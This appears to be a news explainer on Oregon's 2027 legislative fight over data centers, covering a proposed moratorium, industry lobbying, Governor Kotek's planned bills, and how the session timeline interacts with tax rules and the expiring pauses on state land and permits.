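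The three-year moratorium had gained little support by then. Carpenter defended it as what "thousands and thousands of community members" wanted. But some legislators who were skeptical of data centers worried privately that a long moratorium, or very strict rules, would send companies to states that let them run on coal and natural gas. That could happen with some projects, and it is a serious objection on climate grounds, but it does not address residents' worries about local wells or school budgets.

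The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon and Google, ran ads in the fall about the industry's economic contribution and its commitment to efficiency. The industry had signaled that it could accept disclosure of water and power use, which it had long resisted, so the reporting rules are the easiest part of the package to pass. The fights are likely to be over taxes, clean energy and diesel, where the committee's proposals would cost companies the most.

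### The 2027 session

Kotek has promised her own bill on water use, transparency, energy use and sources of electricity. She did not list taxes, so legislators may have to lead on that issue. In November her policy staff met virtually with lawmakers but gave no details, and some lawmakers expected the work to take much longer than 60 days. Kotek also plans a bill to turn Business Oregon into a new Department of Commerce.

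The dates leave little time between a new law and the end of the state's pauses:

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 19 | Session begins |
| About March 20 | Kotek's 60-day target |
| June 27 | 160-day limit on the session, unless lawmakers extend it |
| July 1 | State-land pause ends; the permit pause also runs until July |
| Late September | New laws without an emergency clause take effect, if the session ends on June 27 |

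Without an emergency clause, a bill passed by March wouldn't take effect before July, because the waiting period starts only when the session ends. The state constitution doesn't allow an emergency clause in a bill that regulates taxes or exemptions, but legislators could put the water, secrecy and energy rules in a separate bill so that those could take effect sooner. New taxes on equipment or electricity would also need three-fifths of the votes in each chamber, as all bills that raise revenue do.

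The delay matters less for the tax breaks. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the current exclusion from enterprise zones lasts until 90 days after the session ends, so a new tax law could take effect almost exactly when it expires. The long-term rural program has no such exclusion, and companies could keep applying to it through the summer. Kotek would have to extend her order on pollution permits if lawmakers' rules were not in force by July, and she might have to defend it in court again.
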